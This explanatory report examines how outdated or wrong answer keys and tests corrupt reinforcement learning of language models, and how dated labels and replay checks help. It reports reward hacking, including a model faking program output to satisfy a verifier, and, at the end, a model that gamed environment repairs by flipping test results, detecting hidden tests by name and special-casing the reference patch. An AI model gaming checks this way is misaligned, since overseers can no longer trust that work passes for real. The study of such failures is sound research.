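| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A single "China" in a group of eight attempts receives a large advantage, so the old answer affects training even if the model rarely gives it. If the model gives it 1% of the time, about 8% of groups will contain at least one. At 5%, about 34% will. Developers often train on the same questions several times, and each update makes the old answer more likely in the next round. This can continue until all eight attempts answer "China". The advantages are then zero again, but the pass rate is now 100%, so the model appears to have mastered the question.

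Other training setups can do harm even when no response gives the old answer. Jin and colleagues also trained Search-R1 with PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network learns to predict the reward. If that network predicts 0.5 and all eight "India" answers earn 0, all eight receive a negative advantage, at least until the network learns to predict 0. A reward for abstaining has a similar effect under GRPO. If "I don't know" earns 0.5, one such response among seven "India" answers receives an advantage of +2.65, so the model learns to stop answering when it is trained on the expired key.

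With code, too, the model learns nothing from a broken test suite that rejects every solution. But if the suite rejects only solutions written for the current version of a library, training rewards whatever old-style solutions the model still produces.

### Why the average error rate is misleading

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Their starting point is random error. Let $r^*$ be the reward that a perfect verifier would give and $\tilde r$ the reward that the real one gives. If the false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ are the same for all questions, the average reward is

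$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

The first term is the same for right and wrong responses, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The rest of the signal is scaled by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$ its verdicts carry no information, and below zero, training on them moves the model in the wrong direction. One theoretical analysis in the survey predicts that if $J$ stays positive, random errors merely slow learning.

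Suppose a key has 1,000 questions, 20 of which have expired, and the model answers each of those 20 with either the current answer or the old one. The key rejects every current answer and accepts every old one, so $J = -1$ on those questions. On the other 980, $J = 1$. The average is 0.96, which would make this a very good verifier if its errors were random. But the model learns the old answers to the 20 expired questions as fast as it learns the correct answers to the other 980. Longer training can make up for random errors, but here it reinforces the old answers.

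If the model never gives the old answers, as when all eight attempts answer "India", the false-positive rate on those 20 questions is 0, and so is $J$.

Experiments with random errors mostly confirm that models tolerate them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training on programming tasks while randomly changing some verdicts. With both error rates at 5%, the best average score on the unit tests was 0.892. Raising only the false-negative rate to 50% gave 0.896, and raising only the false-positive rate to 50% gave 0.878. With both at 50%, where $J = 0$, the best score was 0.781. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the small differences mean little.

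Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that looks closer to expiry because it reversed the rewards for whole questions. With 40% of the questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. (Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed.)

That result probably understates the harm to a model's factual knowledge. Mathematics problems share methods, so a model can learn a method from the correctly labeled problems and apply it to the rest. But it can't learn which country has the most people from correct labels about other countries. A model may therefore learn a general skill such as reasoning or searching despite a fair number of expired labels, but still get the facts those labels concern wrong.

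### Which kind of error does expiry produce?

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it doesn't depend on the question or on anything about the response except whether it is right. Otherwise, they call it systematic. Expired labels produce systematic errors because the answer key produces the same wrong verdict on the same question every time.

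To compare the effects, the researchers trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added known faults to a perfect verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as usual, because they switched to another format. When it rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese.

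Wrongly accepted responses did more damage. One verifier accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and still did most of its sums correctly, but according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output.

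These outcomes depended on how often the model already produced the accepted pattern and whether that pattern usually accompanied correct work. The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict them. Adding "Certainly" had little effect on the model's arithmetic, but when the model pretended to run a program, it did so instead of doing the arithmetic.

An expired fact is less dangerous than the "python" fault because the model can't use it everywhere. The answer "China" earns a reward on the population question and almost nowhere else. Gupta and Joshi find that errors tied to particular questions reduce accuracy gradually or by a limited amount.

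Other expired graders do accept one pattern across many tasks. If the developer now wants more helpful refusals, old safety labels that favour a bare refusal still reward it on every sensitive request. If newer libraries have removed the bugs from a set of repair tasks, a model can earn the reward by leaving the code unchanged. Training is more likely to plateau or collapse in these cases.

Egashira and colleagues also tested a partial remedy: using the perfect verifier on some training steps. Where accuracy had stalled, using it on one step in ten undid most of the damage. In the "python" case, it was needed on every second step. The models usually kept the accepted word but also learned to do the sum correctly, which satisfied both verifiers.

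That compromise is rarely possible with an outdated fact, since one answer can't match both "China" and "India". If an accurate key graded one step in ten and the expired key graded the rest, most updates would still push the model towards "China". The exception is a lenient key that accepts any response containing the stored answer, because the model could then learn to name both countries.

### When the wrong label matches the model's own mistake

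A model would often give the outdated answer itself, because much of its training text predates the change. In the closest experiment to this situation, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose reference answers were wrong answers the same model had given earlier (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*).

Previous researchers had found that training on data with wrong labels did surprisingly little harm. Zhu and Kang rechecked the labels and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Removing those left 12,769 problems with only wrong labels.

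Models trained on these labels scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than models trained on correct ones, depending on the benchmark. They did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

Zhu and Kang call the mechanism a confirmation bias loop. The model can earn rewards by repeating its existing mistakes, so it repeats them more often and explores less. The trained model still beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt per problem, but it solved up to 6.1 percentage points fewer problems when each had several. This suggests that training had made the model less likely to produce some correct solutions. Training on expired labels could likewise make a model less likely to give the current answer.

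Labels that match none of the model's answers may not be harmless. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as reference answers in the same study, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained level. The study doesn't establish why, but an occasional lucky match may have had a large effect, since a single success in a group of 16 attempts receives an advantage of about +3.9.

Zhu and Kang tried five refinements of GRPO on data with half the labels wrong. None did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO, and all were more than 3 points below a model trained on correct labels. One of these methods corrects the reward using an estimate of the error rate, but it failed even when the researchers supplied the true rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, it failed because it assumes that errors fall randomly across questions.

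Natural labelling mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

These labels were wrong from the start rather than expired. But GRPO doesn't use a label's history, so a wrong label that matches the model's own answer should have the same effect whatever its origin. If the mathematics results carried over to facts, training on an answer key with 3% of its answers expired would lower overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, mostly on the questions whose answers had changed.

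### Does the damage spread to other questions?

The 814 training runs in Yue and Vance's study suggest that a single wrong verdict has little effect on a model's answers to other questions, but that repeatedly rejecting its answers to one kind of question can affect how it answers that kind in general. Yue and Vance trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run trained a model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

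To study isolated errors, the researchers built a grader that accepted about 35% of wrong answers. It chose them using a number computed from the text of the question and answer, so its errors had no pattern, but it always made the same decision on the same pair. By the end of training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, so the model had found and memorised wrong answers that the grader accepted. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of wrong answers, as expected by chance. One expired label in an otherwise correct answer key should likewise do little damage beyond its own question.

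The results were very different when the errors concerned one kind of question. The training set included 17 questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 12 of them correctly. One LLM judge, set to a strict standard, rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training with that judge, Llama was tested on other former-state capitals that it had known before training, and it replied "I don't know" for 98% of them. It still answered questions about present-day states.

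Yue and Vance then changed only the verdicts on the 12 training answers, leaving the rest of the grader alone:

| Grader | Correct answers rejected, of 12 | Known former-state capitals that Llama refused |
|---|---|---|
| As lenient as the answer key | 0 | 5% |
| As lenient as the answer key | 12 | 90% |
| Strict | 0 | 31% |
| Strict | 4 | 85% |
| Strict | 12 | 97% |

(The two graders copied the other verdicts of different judges, so only rows for the same grader are directly comparable.)

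When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", models trained with the first judge gave the right capital 94% of the time, so they had not lost this information. The usual statistics did not reveal the problem, because models trained with strict judges refused about as many known answers overall as models trained with equally strict random rejections. The refusals fell on different questions, so a developer would have to count them separately for each kind of question to notice.

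Answer keys that reject correct answers can also cause refusals. The key for one version of Natural Questions rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers because they didn't match its short reference strings. This happened across all kinds of questions, and the models became more likely to abstain on any question. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and Qwen2.5-7B answered "I don't know" to every new question in four of six runs.

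Applying these results to expired labels is an inference, because the errors came from judges, string matching and the researchers' own edits, not from the passage of time. But there is good reason to suspect that errors from expired labels could spread in the same way, since they also tend to concern one kind of question. Four rejections out of 12 were enough to make Llama refuse most questions about former-state capitals under the strict grader, and about a third of the time-sensitive answers in some older benchmarks are outdated. An answer key of that age might reject a similar share of correct answers about sports coaches or government ministers. After a reform like Vietnam's, it might reject nearly all current answers about addresses.

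A model trained on expired labels might stop answering questions about coaches if abstaining earns some reward. If abstaining earns nothing, the model might start to favour older names, even for clubs that were not in the training data, but nobody has tested this. Unlike Yue and Vance's rejections, expired labels reward a particular wrong answer.

Outdated code may spread more easily than outdated facts. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer carries over to new questions. In all eight runs, training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers elsewhere. An old library's function names and style are part of a program's form, so a model trained on tests that accept only old-style code may also write it in projects that use the library's current version.

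The evidence comes from short factual questions, and a penalty kept the trained models close to their starting point. Without the penalty, 22% to 94% of their answers to new questions changed. In a separate experiment on refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster by kind, so Yue and Vance could not test whether the rejections would spread.

### How many of Search-R1's training labels were defective?

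Researchers have used the training questions for Search-R1 in many later studies, so defects in them could matter widely. Zhang and colleagues, who built the invented world of SearchGym, audited these questions by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct look for four kinds of problem. It flagged 20.64% of them:

| Problem | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sensitive | 12.75% | The stored rank of India's economy is seventh; the audit gives fourth |
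| Unclear | 4.71% | "when does 13 reasons why season 2 episode 1?" |
| Factually wrong | 2.82% | The stored name of the monkey in *The Lion King* is Kwaheri, not Rafiki |
| Mixed languages | 0.36% | A question partly in Spanish has a stored answer in English |

The 12.75% will include many labels that have not expired, because the reason given in the audit for its examples is only that the answer "can change over time". If about a third had expired, as in some older benchmarks, that would be roughly 4% of the training labels, but the audit doesn't include the actual share.

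Zhang and colleagues relied on a single model and report no human check of its decisions. The categories also overlap. For the question "who was the 2nd longest serving chief minister in india?", the audit classes the stored answer, Indira Gandhi, as a factual error because she was prime minister and never a chief minister. But the question is also time-sensitive, because the right answer changes as politicians serve longer.

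### Did the defects make training collapse?

Zhang and colleagues say these defects made Search-R1's training fail, because bad labels penalised correct reasoning. Its average reward became unstable and then collapsed after about 160 steps, while the reward in SearchGym rose steadily.

The comparison can't establish this, because the two projects differed in much more than the quality of their labels:

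| | Search-R1 | SearchGym |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Natural Questions and HotpotQA, mixed together | Invented questions, starting with simpler ones |
| Documents | 2018 Wikipedia | Pages written from the same facts as the questions |
| Actions | Search, which returns passages | Search, then open a chosen page |
| Reward | Exact match with the stored answer | Share of words in common with the stored answer |
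| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | Yes | No |

Zhang and colleagues took the Search-R1 curve from that project's public logs and did not rerun the training. They also don't report training with Search-R1's method after removing the 20.64% of questions that the audit flagged, which would directly test whether training still collapses without them.

Their own results show that the algorithm matters even when the labels stay the same. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the PPO version of Search-R1 averaged 52.6% on seven question sets and the GRPO version 39.7%. SearchGym's model scored 58.6%, so the choice of algorithm made a larger difference than the step from the better Search-R1 model to SearchGym. (With the instruction-tuned model, GRPO did slightly better than PPO.)

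Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence against the explanation in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They trained four models on Search-R1's questions with the same 2018 Wikipedia. Under ordinary GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps. When they added a penalty for updates that make a good response less likely, and kept the same labels, none of the four collapsed, and Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average score rose from 35.0% to 48.0%.

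Deng and colleagues trace the collapse to the overlap between right and wrong responses. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. When GRPO penalises such a response for its final answer, it also makes the good first search less likely. The model becomes less confident, which makes later updates larger and more erratic, until training fails.

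Expired labels could add to this problem because the up-to-date answers they reject may follow good searches. But training in the experiment remained stable with all the original defects in place, so those defects alone are not enough to cause a collapse. Other researchers treat collapse as a normal risk with this data. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) describes runs of up to 600 steps on the same questions, with a rule for stopping early if the reward collapsed.

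### When an old label fits an old document collection

Many of the labels the audit calls time-sensitive may have been right for Search-R1's task, since labels of that age often agree with its 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Where they agreed, an attempt earned the reward for following the retrieved passages but not for giving a newer answer from memory.

This teaches the model to follow its sources, which is mostly what developers want from a search agent. The same model might well report the current answer if it were connected to the live web. By contrast, a model trained without search can learn only the old answer from the old label. Search-R1's model may learn some of the old fact too. Search-R1 excludes the retrieved passages from the update, but the model writes the final answer itself, so the update still reinforces that answer.

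The benefit depends on whether the documents support the label. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that this support is often missing. They chose 9,000 training questions from HotpotQA and two similar datasets and looked for the supporting documents in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. At least some of the documents were missing for 3,321 questions (37%).

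A model trained by Search-R1's method answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once, apparently from memory. It got 831 of them right on every attempt and learned nothing from these, because under GRPO a question has no effect when all attempts succeed or all fail. On the other 866, some attempts succeeded and some failed, so training rewarded the model for guessing well without evidence.

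Across four training methods, the incomplete collection lowered scores by 2 to 6 points compared with one that included the missing documents. The models still completed training, which is further evidence that a large share of flawed questions need not cause a collapse. When Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,321 questions instead, the gap between the two collections shrank to about one point or less, so the old documents did little harm as long as they contained the evidence for the labels.

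## How can a label record when it is true?

Most answer keys store a question and an answer but no dates, so a grader can't distinguish an expired label from a sound one. To tell them apart, a label needs a validity period, which is the time during which the answer is true, and a record date, which is when someone wrote the answer down or last checked it.

Database designers have separated these two dates since the 1980s. Jensen and Snodgrass (1996), in *Semantics of Time-Varying Information*, call them valid time and transaction time, and a database that keeps both is bitemporal. Valid time can be in the past or the future, and people can correct it. Transaction time can't extend past the present, because nobody knows what the database will contain tomorrow. Nobody can change it afterwards, because that would misstate what the database contained in the past.

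*Temporal Patterns*, an essay on software design, describes a firm that ran its payroll on 25 February believing that an employee's rate was $100, and later found that it was not. The firm needs both the corrected rate, to work out what it owes him, and the old one, to explain the cheque he cashed. Similarly, if a developer overwrites the label "China" with "India", nobody can later explain why a training run in 2022 rewarded "China".

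One date is enough if people update the database as soon as the world changes, but few answer keys are updated that promptly. People also copy answers from one dataset to another. Jensen and Snodgrass recommend keeping the earlier record dates when data move between databases. If SelfAware's answers had come with their original record dates, anyone could have seen how old they were.

### A complete record

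For the question of which country has the largest population, a full record could include when each answer was true. India's start date is the UN's approximate date for when it overtook China. China had ranked first since at least 1950, when the UN's data begin, according to Shepparton News' *India population to be world's largest by mid-year* (2023).

| Field | Current answer | Earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
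| Question | What is the most populated country in the world? | Same |
| Answer | India | China |
| Valid from | April 2023 (approximate) | 1950 or earlier |
| Valid until | Unknown | April 2023 (approximate) |
| Source | UN population estimates, 2024 revision | Same |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 (invented) | 1 December 2026 (invented) |
| Expected rate of change | After many years | Never |

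The expected rate uses two of RecencyQA's classes. "After many years" suits India because the UN expects it to remain the most populous country through 2100, according to Onmanorama (2024). The UN DESA brief *India overtakes China as the world’s most populous country* projects that India will have over 350 million more people than China by 2050.

To grade a response, a program first finds the date $t$ that the question concerns, or uses today's date if the question gives none. It then looks for the record that was valid on that date. If the answer is valid from $f$ until $u$, the record applies when

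$$f \le t < u.$$

The period includes its first day but not its last, so the records for China and India never overlap. The program compares the response with the selected answer and saves the reward with the date and the version of the record.

Suppose that the developer entered "China" in 2018 and added "India" on 1 June 2023, a few weeks late. The right answer then depends on which version of the records the grader uses:

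| Date the question concerns | Records used | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Today's | China |
| December 2026 | Today's | India |
| May 2023 | Today's | India |
| May 2023 | As they stood in May 2023 | China |

A developer who wants to regrade old responses correctly needs the third row. The fourth row reproduces the reward a model received in May 2023, which helps explain what the model learned.

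### Dating the question, looking up the answer or dropping the question

A developer can avoid looking up the current answer by writing a date such as 2015 into the question. The label then can't expire, but a correct response no longer shows that the model knows the current answer.

An answer that states the date it applies to may still need correcting. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the population of Seychelles in mid-2023 at 128,000, about 20,000 more than the UN's 2022 revision did, because of new census data. A label based on the older figure was wrong from the start rather than expired, but the date it was recorded shows that it came from the older estimate.

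Another option is to leave the date out of the question and look up the currently valid answer when grading. This tests current knowledge, but someone has to keep the record of answers up to date, and the same response can earn a reward in March and none in May. The model also needs today's date and usually a search tool, in case the answer changed after its training cutoff.

The third option is to drop every question whose answer can change. Pletenev and colleagues built a classifier to identify such questions. Their data consist mainly of factual questions that people had asked an AI chat assistant in Russian. Linguists wrote the answers and labelled each question as evergreen or changeable. Most were changeable, so the researchers added 1,449 questions written by GPT-4.1 to balance the set. GPT-4.1 translated all 4,757 questions into English and then into French, German, Hebrew, Arabic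 and Chinese.

The classifier is a small multilingual model trained on 3,487 of the questions. On the other 1,270, its average F1 score was 0.906, ranging from 0.897 in Chinese to 0.913 in English. Random guessing scored 0.637, and the best of 12 general language models scored 0.875. The classifier scored 0.848 on translated questions from FreshQA, a separate dataset, but the researchers had also used that dataset to choose between models.

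Filtering with this classifier would remove, on average, about 10% of the questions in six popular datasets. It would remove a much larger share of the questions people ask in practice, since most of the original questions to the chat assistant were changeable.

Training a search agent only on questions with stable answers would deprive it of especially useful practice, because it would remove many of the questions that most need a search. Pletenev and colleagues recorded when GPT-4o chose to search the web while answering 400 questions. Its choices had a correlation of at least 0.66 with whether the answer could change, but at most 0.36 with measures of other models' uncertainty.

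The classifier wrongly flags stable questions about twice as often as it misses changeable ones. For example, it flagged the area of Liechtenstein but missed the number of works Stephen King has written. It also flagged "Who was recognized as the best actor in 2024?", so it could discard questions that a developer had already made permanent by adding a date.

Even labels that matched the linguists' perfectly would miss some changes. The linguists usually treated a fact as established if it had not changed for 20 to 30 years. By that rule alone, the most populated country would have counted as evergreen in 2015, because China had led for at least 65 years.

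### Training a legal search agent with dated law

*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses dated law in reinforcement learning. Its agent, LegalSearch-R1, is based on Qwen2.5-7B and can search both the web and a collection of 16 major Chinese statutes. The collection includes every past version of each statute and the dates when each article was in force. When the agent sends a query, another language model extracts any date in it. A filter should then keep only the articles whose validity periods overlap with that date.

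In one of the test cases, a couple left three conflicting wills: a handwritten one from 2001, a notarised one from 2002 and an audio recording from 2004, the year they both died. The old Inheritance Law gives priority to the notarised will, while the Civil Code, in force since 2021, gives priority to the latest one. LegalSearch-R1 included "2004" in its query and correctly chose the notarised will.

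Fan and colleagues credit the filter with returning the old law instead of the Civil Code. But the transcript shows that the search returned articles from both, so the model still had to choose between them.

The training set has 3,584 questions in seven tasks, and 2,104 of the questions mention a year. The year doesn't always affect the answer, because the same act may lead to the same criminal charge in 2010 and 2020. Fan and colleagues designed one task, reciting an article of law, so that the year would affect the answer. Law students selected articles that had changed significantly between 2000 and 2025, across 13 versions of three Chinese laws. The answer to one question, set in March 2004, is the text of Article 46 of the Criminal Procedure Law then in force.

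The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one or a badly formatted response. Most tasks require an exact match with the reference answer, but an LLM judge grades legal advice. A recited article must score at least 0.95 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many characters two texts share in the same order.

An outdated text can still pass that threshold. Suppose an amendment reduces a prison term from five years to three by changing four characters in a 200-character article. The old text still scores 0.98 and earns the full reward. The students could select small changes like this one if the legal meaning changed, but the paper doesn't report how many they selected.

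LegalSearch-R1 received no separate reward for putting a date in a search, but its dated searches rose from about 100 to more than 250 over 112 training steps. In testing, it made 502 dated searches on the seven training tasks and 537 on six unfamiliar ones, while agents trained with earlier methods made between 97 and 227.

Fan and colleagues report that LegalSearch-R1 beat other systems by 57.7% to 80.3% on "temporal consistency", but they give no formula for this measure. The 57.7% equals the difference between 537 and 227 searches that mention a date, divided by 537, so the measure seems to count these searches, not answers that apply the right version of the law. The counts also aren't adjusted for the total number of searches, so an agent that searches more often will tend to have a higher count.

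The recitation task gives better evidence about answers. LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100 on it, compared with 63.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, the next best system, which had no search tools. LegalSearch-R1 led DeepSeek-V3.2 by an average of 5.3 points across all seven tasks, but by 0.7 points when recitation is excluded.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dating the labels. The rival search agents started from the same model as LegalSearch-R1 and trained on the same legal questions, so they had dated labels too, but their tools and training methods differed. When Fan and colleagues trained their agent without the statute collection, its final reward fell from 0.561 to 0.469, but this removed the text of the law along with its dates. A direct test would keep the collection and remove only the validity periods, or train on the same questions without their dates.

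### Teaching a model to respect a cutoff date

A model also has to use the date it receives. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer as if it were an earlier date. For instance, if the prompt sets the date to 1 May 2015, a description of Twitter shouldn't mention that Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

Temporal critique fine-tuning uses written critiques instead of rewards. GPT-5.4 received a question, a cutoff date and a response. It explained whether the response used information from after that date, then gave a verdict. The researchers trained smaller models to produce the same critiques. In testing, these models only answered the questions.

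One test used questions about the date of an unexpected event, with a cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before it happened. A correct answer counted as a leak, because nobody could have known the date by the cutoff.

| Model | Leaks before training | After training on acceptable answers | After training on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 35.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 20.8% | 5.8% |

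Without this training, GPT-5.4 leaked 22% of the dates and Claude Opus 4.6 leaked 21%.

These results may overstate the skill the models gained. The prompt allowed models to answer "I don't know", so a model that always did so would have had no leaks. In a harder test, the models wrote several factual claims about a topic as of a given year. Critique training reduced the share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that used later information from 21.8% to 14.0%, and the share supported by earlier information rose from 61.7% to 66.2%.

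When Ding and colleagues used critiques that checked facts but ignored the cutoff, the results were about the same as with no training (22.0% and 61.8%). This comparison isolates the value of dates better than the legal study does.

Before training, models leaked less when told to use only information available before a date than when told to assume that date was the current one. They also leaked less when the instruction came before the question. A developer who adds dates to questions should check that the model uses them.

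The cutoff in this study is closer to a record date than to a validity period, because it limits answers to what people could have known at the time. With a cutoff at the end of 2023, the best available answer for the population of Seychelles that year was about 108,000. A grader that used only the validity period would apply the later figure of 128,000 and reject that answer.

### When the dates are unknown or disputed

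Many facts are still true when someone records them, so their end date is unknown. Some databases treat such a fact as true forever. Jensen and Snodgrass point out that this is certainly false for someone's employment, and it is also false for most labels. They suggest storing "until now" instead, or "until two days ago" if changes take two days to reach the database. This works only if someone reliably records each change. For most answer keys, it is safer to treat the answer as confirmed up to the last check and only probably right after that.

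The expected rate of change helps estimate that probability. For the club that changed coach four times in ten years, the formula from Elbadry and colleagues gives about an 18% chance that an answer checked six months ago has changed. A developer could leave labels out of training once this chance passes a chosen limit.

A forecast can help a developer decide when to recheck a label, but it is a poor substitute for a known end date and shouldn't determine when the label expires. In 2015, the UN projected that India's population would pass China's by 2022, and in 2017 it moved the date to around 2024, according to Oneindia's *India to overtake China's population by 2024* (2017). A later estimate gave 2027, and the UN's 2022 report then moved the date up to 2023, according to The Hindu's *Decoding the UN report on population trends, estimates* (2022). A developer who had labeled China the most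 populous country and stored "valid until 2027" would have rewarded the wrong answer for more than three years.

People may also disagree about when a change happened. The South China Morning Post's *India may have already overtaken China as the world's most populous nation* (2023) reports an estimate that India had about 5 million more people than China by the end of 2022, several months before the UN's date. According to Shepparton News, demographers say the data are too limited to calculate an exact date. The UN put India's lead in mid-2023 at 2.9 million, or about 0.2% of either country's population, so a small counting error could reverse the order.

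When the evidence doesn't show exactly when an answer became true, a record can store a range for the start date, such as December 2022 to July 2023. For a question about a date in that range, the grader could accept both the old and the new answer or leave the question out. Choosing a single day would make the record look more precise than the evidence behind it.

Missing records are harder to handle because a search may still return something plausible. The collection behind LegalSearch-R1 covers 16 statutes but no court decisions. If another law governs a case, the filter can still return an article that was in force on the right date but doesn't apply. LLM judges had a similar problem with incomplete lists of replaced documents. A developer can reduce this risk by recording which sources were checked and up to what date, and having the grader treat anything outside that coverage as unknown.

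## How are verifiers kept up to date, and what does each update cost?

Dated labels make it easier to see what might have expired, but someone still has to find the faults, repair them, publish a new version and recompute the results. For a task with tests, the easiest way to find faults is to grade submissions whose correct score is already known. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, a post on maintaining benchmarks as developers maintain software, describes two such checks for every new or changed task. The reference solution must earn the full reward, and an agent that does nothing must earn none.

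### What replay checks catch

The first check detects a verifier that has started to reject correct work, and the second detects one that accepts unchanged code. Neither detects a test that still fails before the fix and passes after it, but for a new reason.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) used stricter checks when building 5,545 coding tasks for reinforcement learning. It ran each candidate task in six fresh containers, two with the starting code and four with the reference solution. Both runs with the starting code had to fail and all four with the reference solution had to pass, which also screens out flaky tests.

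A coding agent then attempted each task four times, and a second agent compared the submissions with the task description, the tests and the reference solution. The researchers discarded a task if a submission looked correct but failed, or looked wrong but passed, and the second agent traced the mismatch to the verifier. Unlike a replay, this can catch tests that reject valid alternatives to the reference solution, but it costs far more because an agent has to make new attempts.

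The checks seem worthwhile. A model trained on 3,000 of the resulting tasks did better on three benchmarks than one trained on about 8,000 tasks built without the cleaning and filtering. The comparison covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how much the replays contributed.

Ye and colleagues ran their checks once, before training. To detect drift, a developer has to repeat them, because a replay tests the environment only as it is that day. Replays need no model calls, so running them often is affordable. It is also useful, since BugSwarm once lost about a fifth of its entries between two reruns roughly 12 days apart.

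### Checking the source of an answer

A program can check whether a source still supports an answer in an answer key, even though the key has no reference solution to run. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) does this for 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Each record contains the source's address, the date of access, the date the rule took effect and the sentence that supports the answer. A program fetches each source again and checks that the sentence is still there.

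This check missed an expired answer. One question was about how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive treatment after one episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The answer in the key was a minimum of 10 years or until age 21, based on a 2017 review article. The Australian guideline had reduced the 10-year minimum to five years in 2020, six years before the first model was tested.

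This is probably because the 2017 article still contains the same sentence. A newer source can replace an older one that hasn't changed, so a developer also needs to look for newer editions, as with the replaced internet standards.

### When strong models agree against the key

Epstein tested 28 models. Nineteen gave the current rule on rheumatic fever and were marked wrong, while eight gave the 2017 rule and were marked right. A developer who looked for questions on which most models disagree with the answer key might have found this one. The search costs almost nothing because it uses responses the developer has already saved.

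But models can also agree on a wrong answer. On a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, the key was correct, but 25 of the 28 models gave the earlier rule. A review limited to questions with at least 80% agreement against the key would have included the correct vaccine key and missed the expired key. Epstein concludes that agreement among models is not evidence for or against a key.

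Agreement between models is too weak a reason to change an answer key, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) examined three models' answers to 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, depending on the dataset and the models.

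Agreement is still useful for choosing what to review. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 questions on which all readable answers chose the same option but the answer key listed another. They call these candidates for human review, not errors. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports hand checks of three suspect questions: one had independent evidence of a wrong label, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong option twice.

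Models are especially likely to share an error when a fact has changed, because many of them learned the old version from similar text. After a developer corrects an answer key, models with older training data may all disagree with it. A reviewer should therefore check which answer is more recent instead of counting how many models gave each one. Searching for labels that models disagree with also misses expired labels when the models still give the outdated answer, because that answer matches the key.

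The search also depends on accurate records. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program filled in some model answers from the answer key, which hid disagreements. After this was corrected, there were eleven times as many unanimous conflicts.

### Repair by a model, acceptance by replay

Models can do much of the repair work if something other than the model decides whether the repair succeeded. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a November 2026 study of coding agents, Cuadron and Gupta built 397 software environments from the histories of open-source Python projects. Each environment covers 20 consecutive changes to one project. To test it, they applied the developers' own 20 patches in order and required the hidden tests to pass after every one.

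On the first attempt, 225 of the 397 environments passed. GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to repair the other 172, with at most 80 turns for each. It could edit only the Dockerfile, the list of instructions that builds the environment. Cuadron and Gupta accepted a repair only if the replay passed, whatever the model reported. The model repaired 167 environments, and Cuadron and Gupta dropped the remaining five.

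Drift probably explains some of the 172 failures, but the study does not give their causes. An environment for old code can also fail because of a mistake in its setup, a missing system library or a flaky test.

A later audit found cheating in some of the repairs. Tests for a new feature must fail before the patch that adds it is applied, and some environments met this requirement with code that changed passing results to failing ones. Others had code that detected the hidden tests by name or treated the reference patch as a special case. Cuadron and Gupta dropped 32 environments for such manipulation, equal to about a fifth of the 167 repairs.

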